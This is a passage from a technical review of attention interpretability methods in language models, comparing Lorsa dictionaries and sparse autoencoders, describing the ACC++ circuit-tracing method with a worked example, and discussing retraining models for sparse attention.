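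In earlier Lorsa models, He and colleagues found that Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same attention layer tend to fail on the same tokens, with errors in similar directions. Replacing one with the other is therefore unlikely to remove most of the error. Most units in both were also inactive, which wasted much of their capacity. OpenMOSS's documentation now recommends the same remedy for both, which is to initialize the units in the directions that attention outputs use. This may have helped with the Qwen dictionaries.

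Lorsa also decomposes one layer at a time, while some attention units may extend over several layers. More accurate dictionaries wouldn't remove this limit. He and colleagues also looked for pairs of Lorsa heads in which one determines where the other attends, as in ordinary induction, but their early attempts failed. In the ICLR conference version, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report clean circuits from a toy transformer in which they replaced everything with sparse units. This is encouraging, but a toy transformer has few layers in which errors can build up.

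A direct test would build two graphs for each prompt in Qwen3-1.7B, one from residual-stream autoencoders and one from Lorsa and transcoders. Researchers could then compare how much of the output each graph attributes to the input tokens through paths with no error nodes, and how well each graph predicts the effect of suppressing a feature in the original model.

### Tracing attention without a dictionary

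Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep the original heads and look for the information that makes each one attend where it does. Their method, ACC++, needs a single run of the model and no trained dictionary. It relies on the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, which writes the attention score as

score(t,s) = Σ_k σ_k (x(t) · u_k)(v_k · x(s))

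Each k indexes a channel with a direction u_k for the attending token, a direction v_k for the attended token and a strength σ_k. The residual stream x(t) is the sum of the outputs of the embedding and the earlier heads and MLPs. Each pair of an earlier component and a channel is a candidate signal.

ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank candidate signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes them one at a time, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.25. If removing one signal lowers the weight to 0.6 and removing a second lowers it to 0.2, the search stops and the graph keeps both signals. The method then repeats the search for the heads that produced those signals. Because it includes the softmax, it accounts for competition from other tokens, which QK attribution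 leaves out. It also handles rotary position embeddings by applying the rotations to the token vectors first.

On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the graphs average 87 nodes, compared with 688 for the method's predecessor. In GPT-2 Small, Franco and colleagues found that the circuits differ systematically with the order of the two names. ACC++ shows this dependence on order without attention SAEs, which Kissane and colleagues needed to find the related signal about "and".

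Naming the signals is harder. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, and counted the signal as interpretable if the description fitted its strongest examples significantly better than random ones. This test is lenient, but only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed it, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Channels derived from the weights may mix several features, and the low pass rate in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, suggests that dictionaries still help there.

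ACC++ also explains only part of what attention does. Its edges are signals that cause heads to attend, so it doesn't trace the content that the heads copy. Graphs with frozen attention can trace that content but don't explain why the heads attend where they do. ACC++ may therefore explain why a name-mover head attended to "Mary" without an attention dictionary, but it can't alone explain how the name reached the output.

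The other way to avoid an attention dictionary is to change the model, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* did with GPT-2. The retrained model's attribution graphs needed far fewer heads, so at least some of the spread over heads seems avoidable. With so few connections left, inspecting the remaining heads one by one becomes realistic. A researcher who can choose or retrain the model therefore has less need for Lorsa, but would still have to work out what each head copies.
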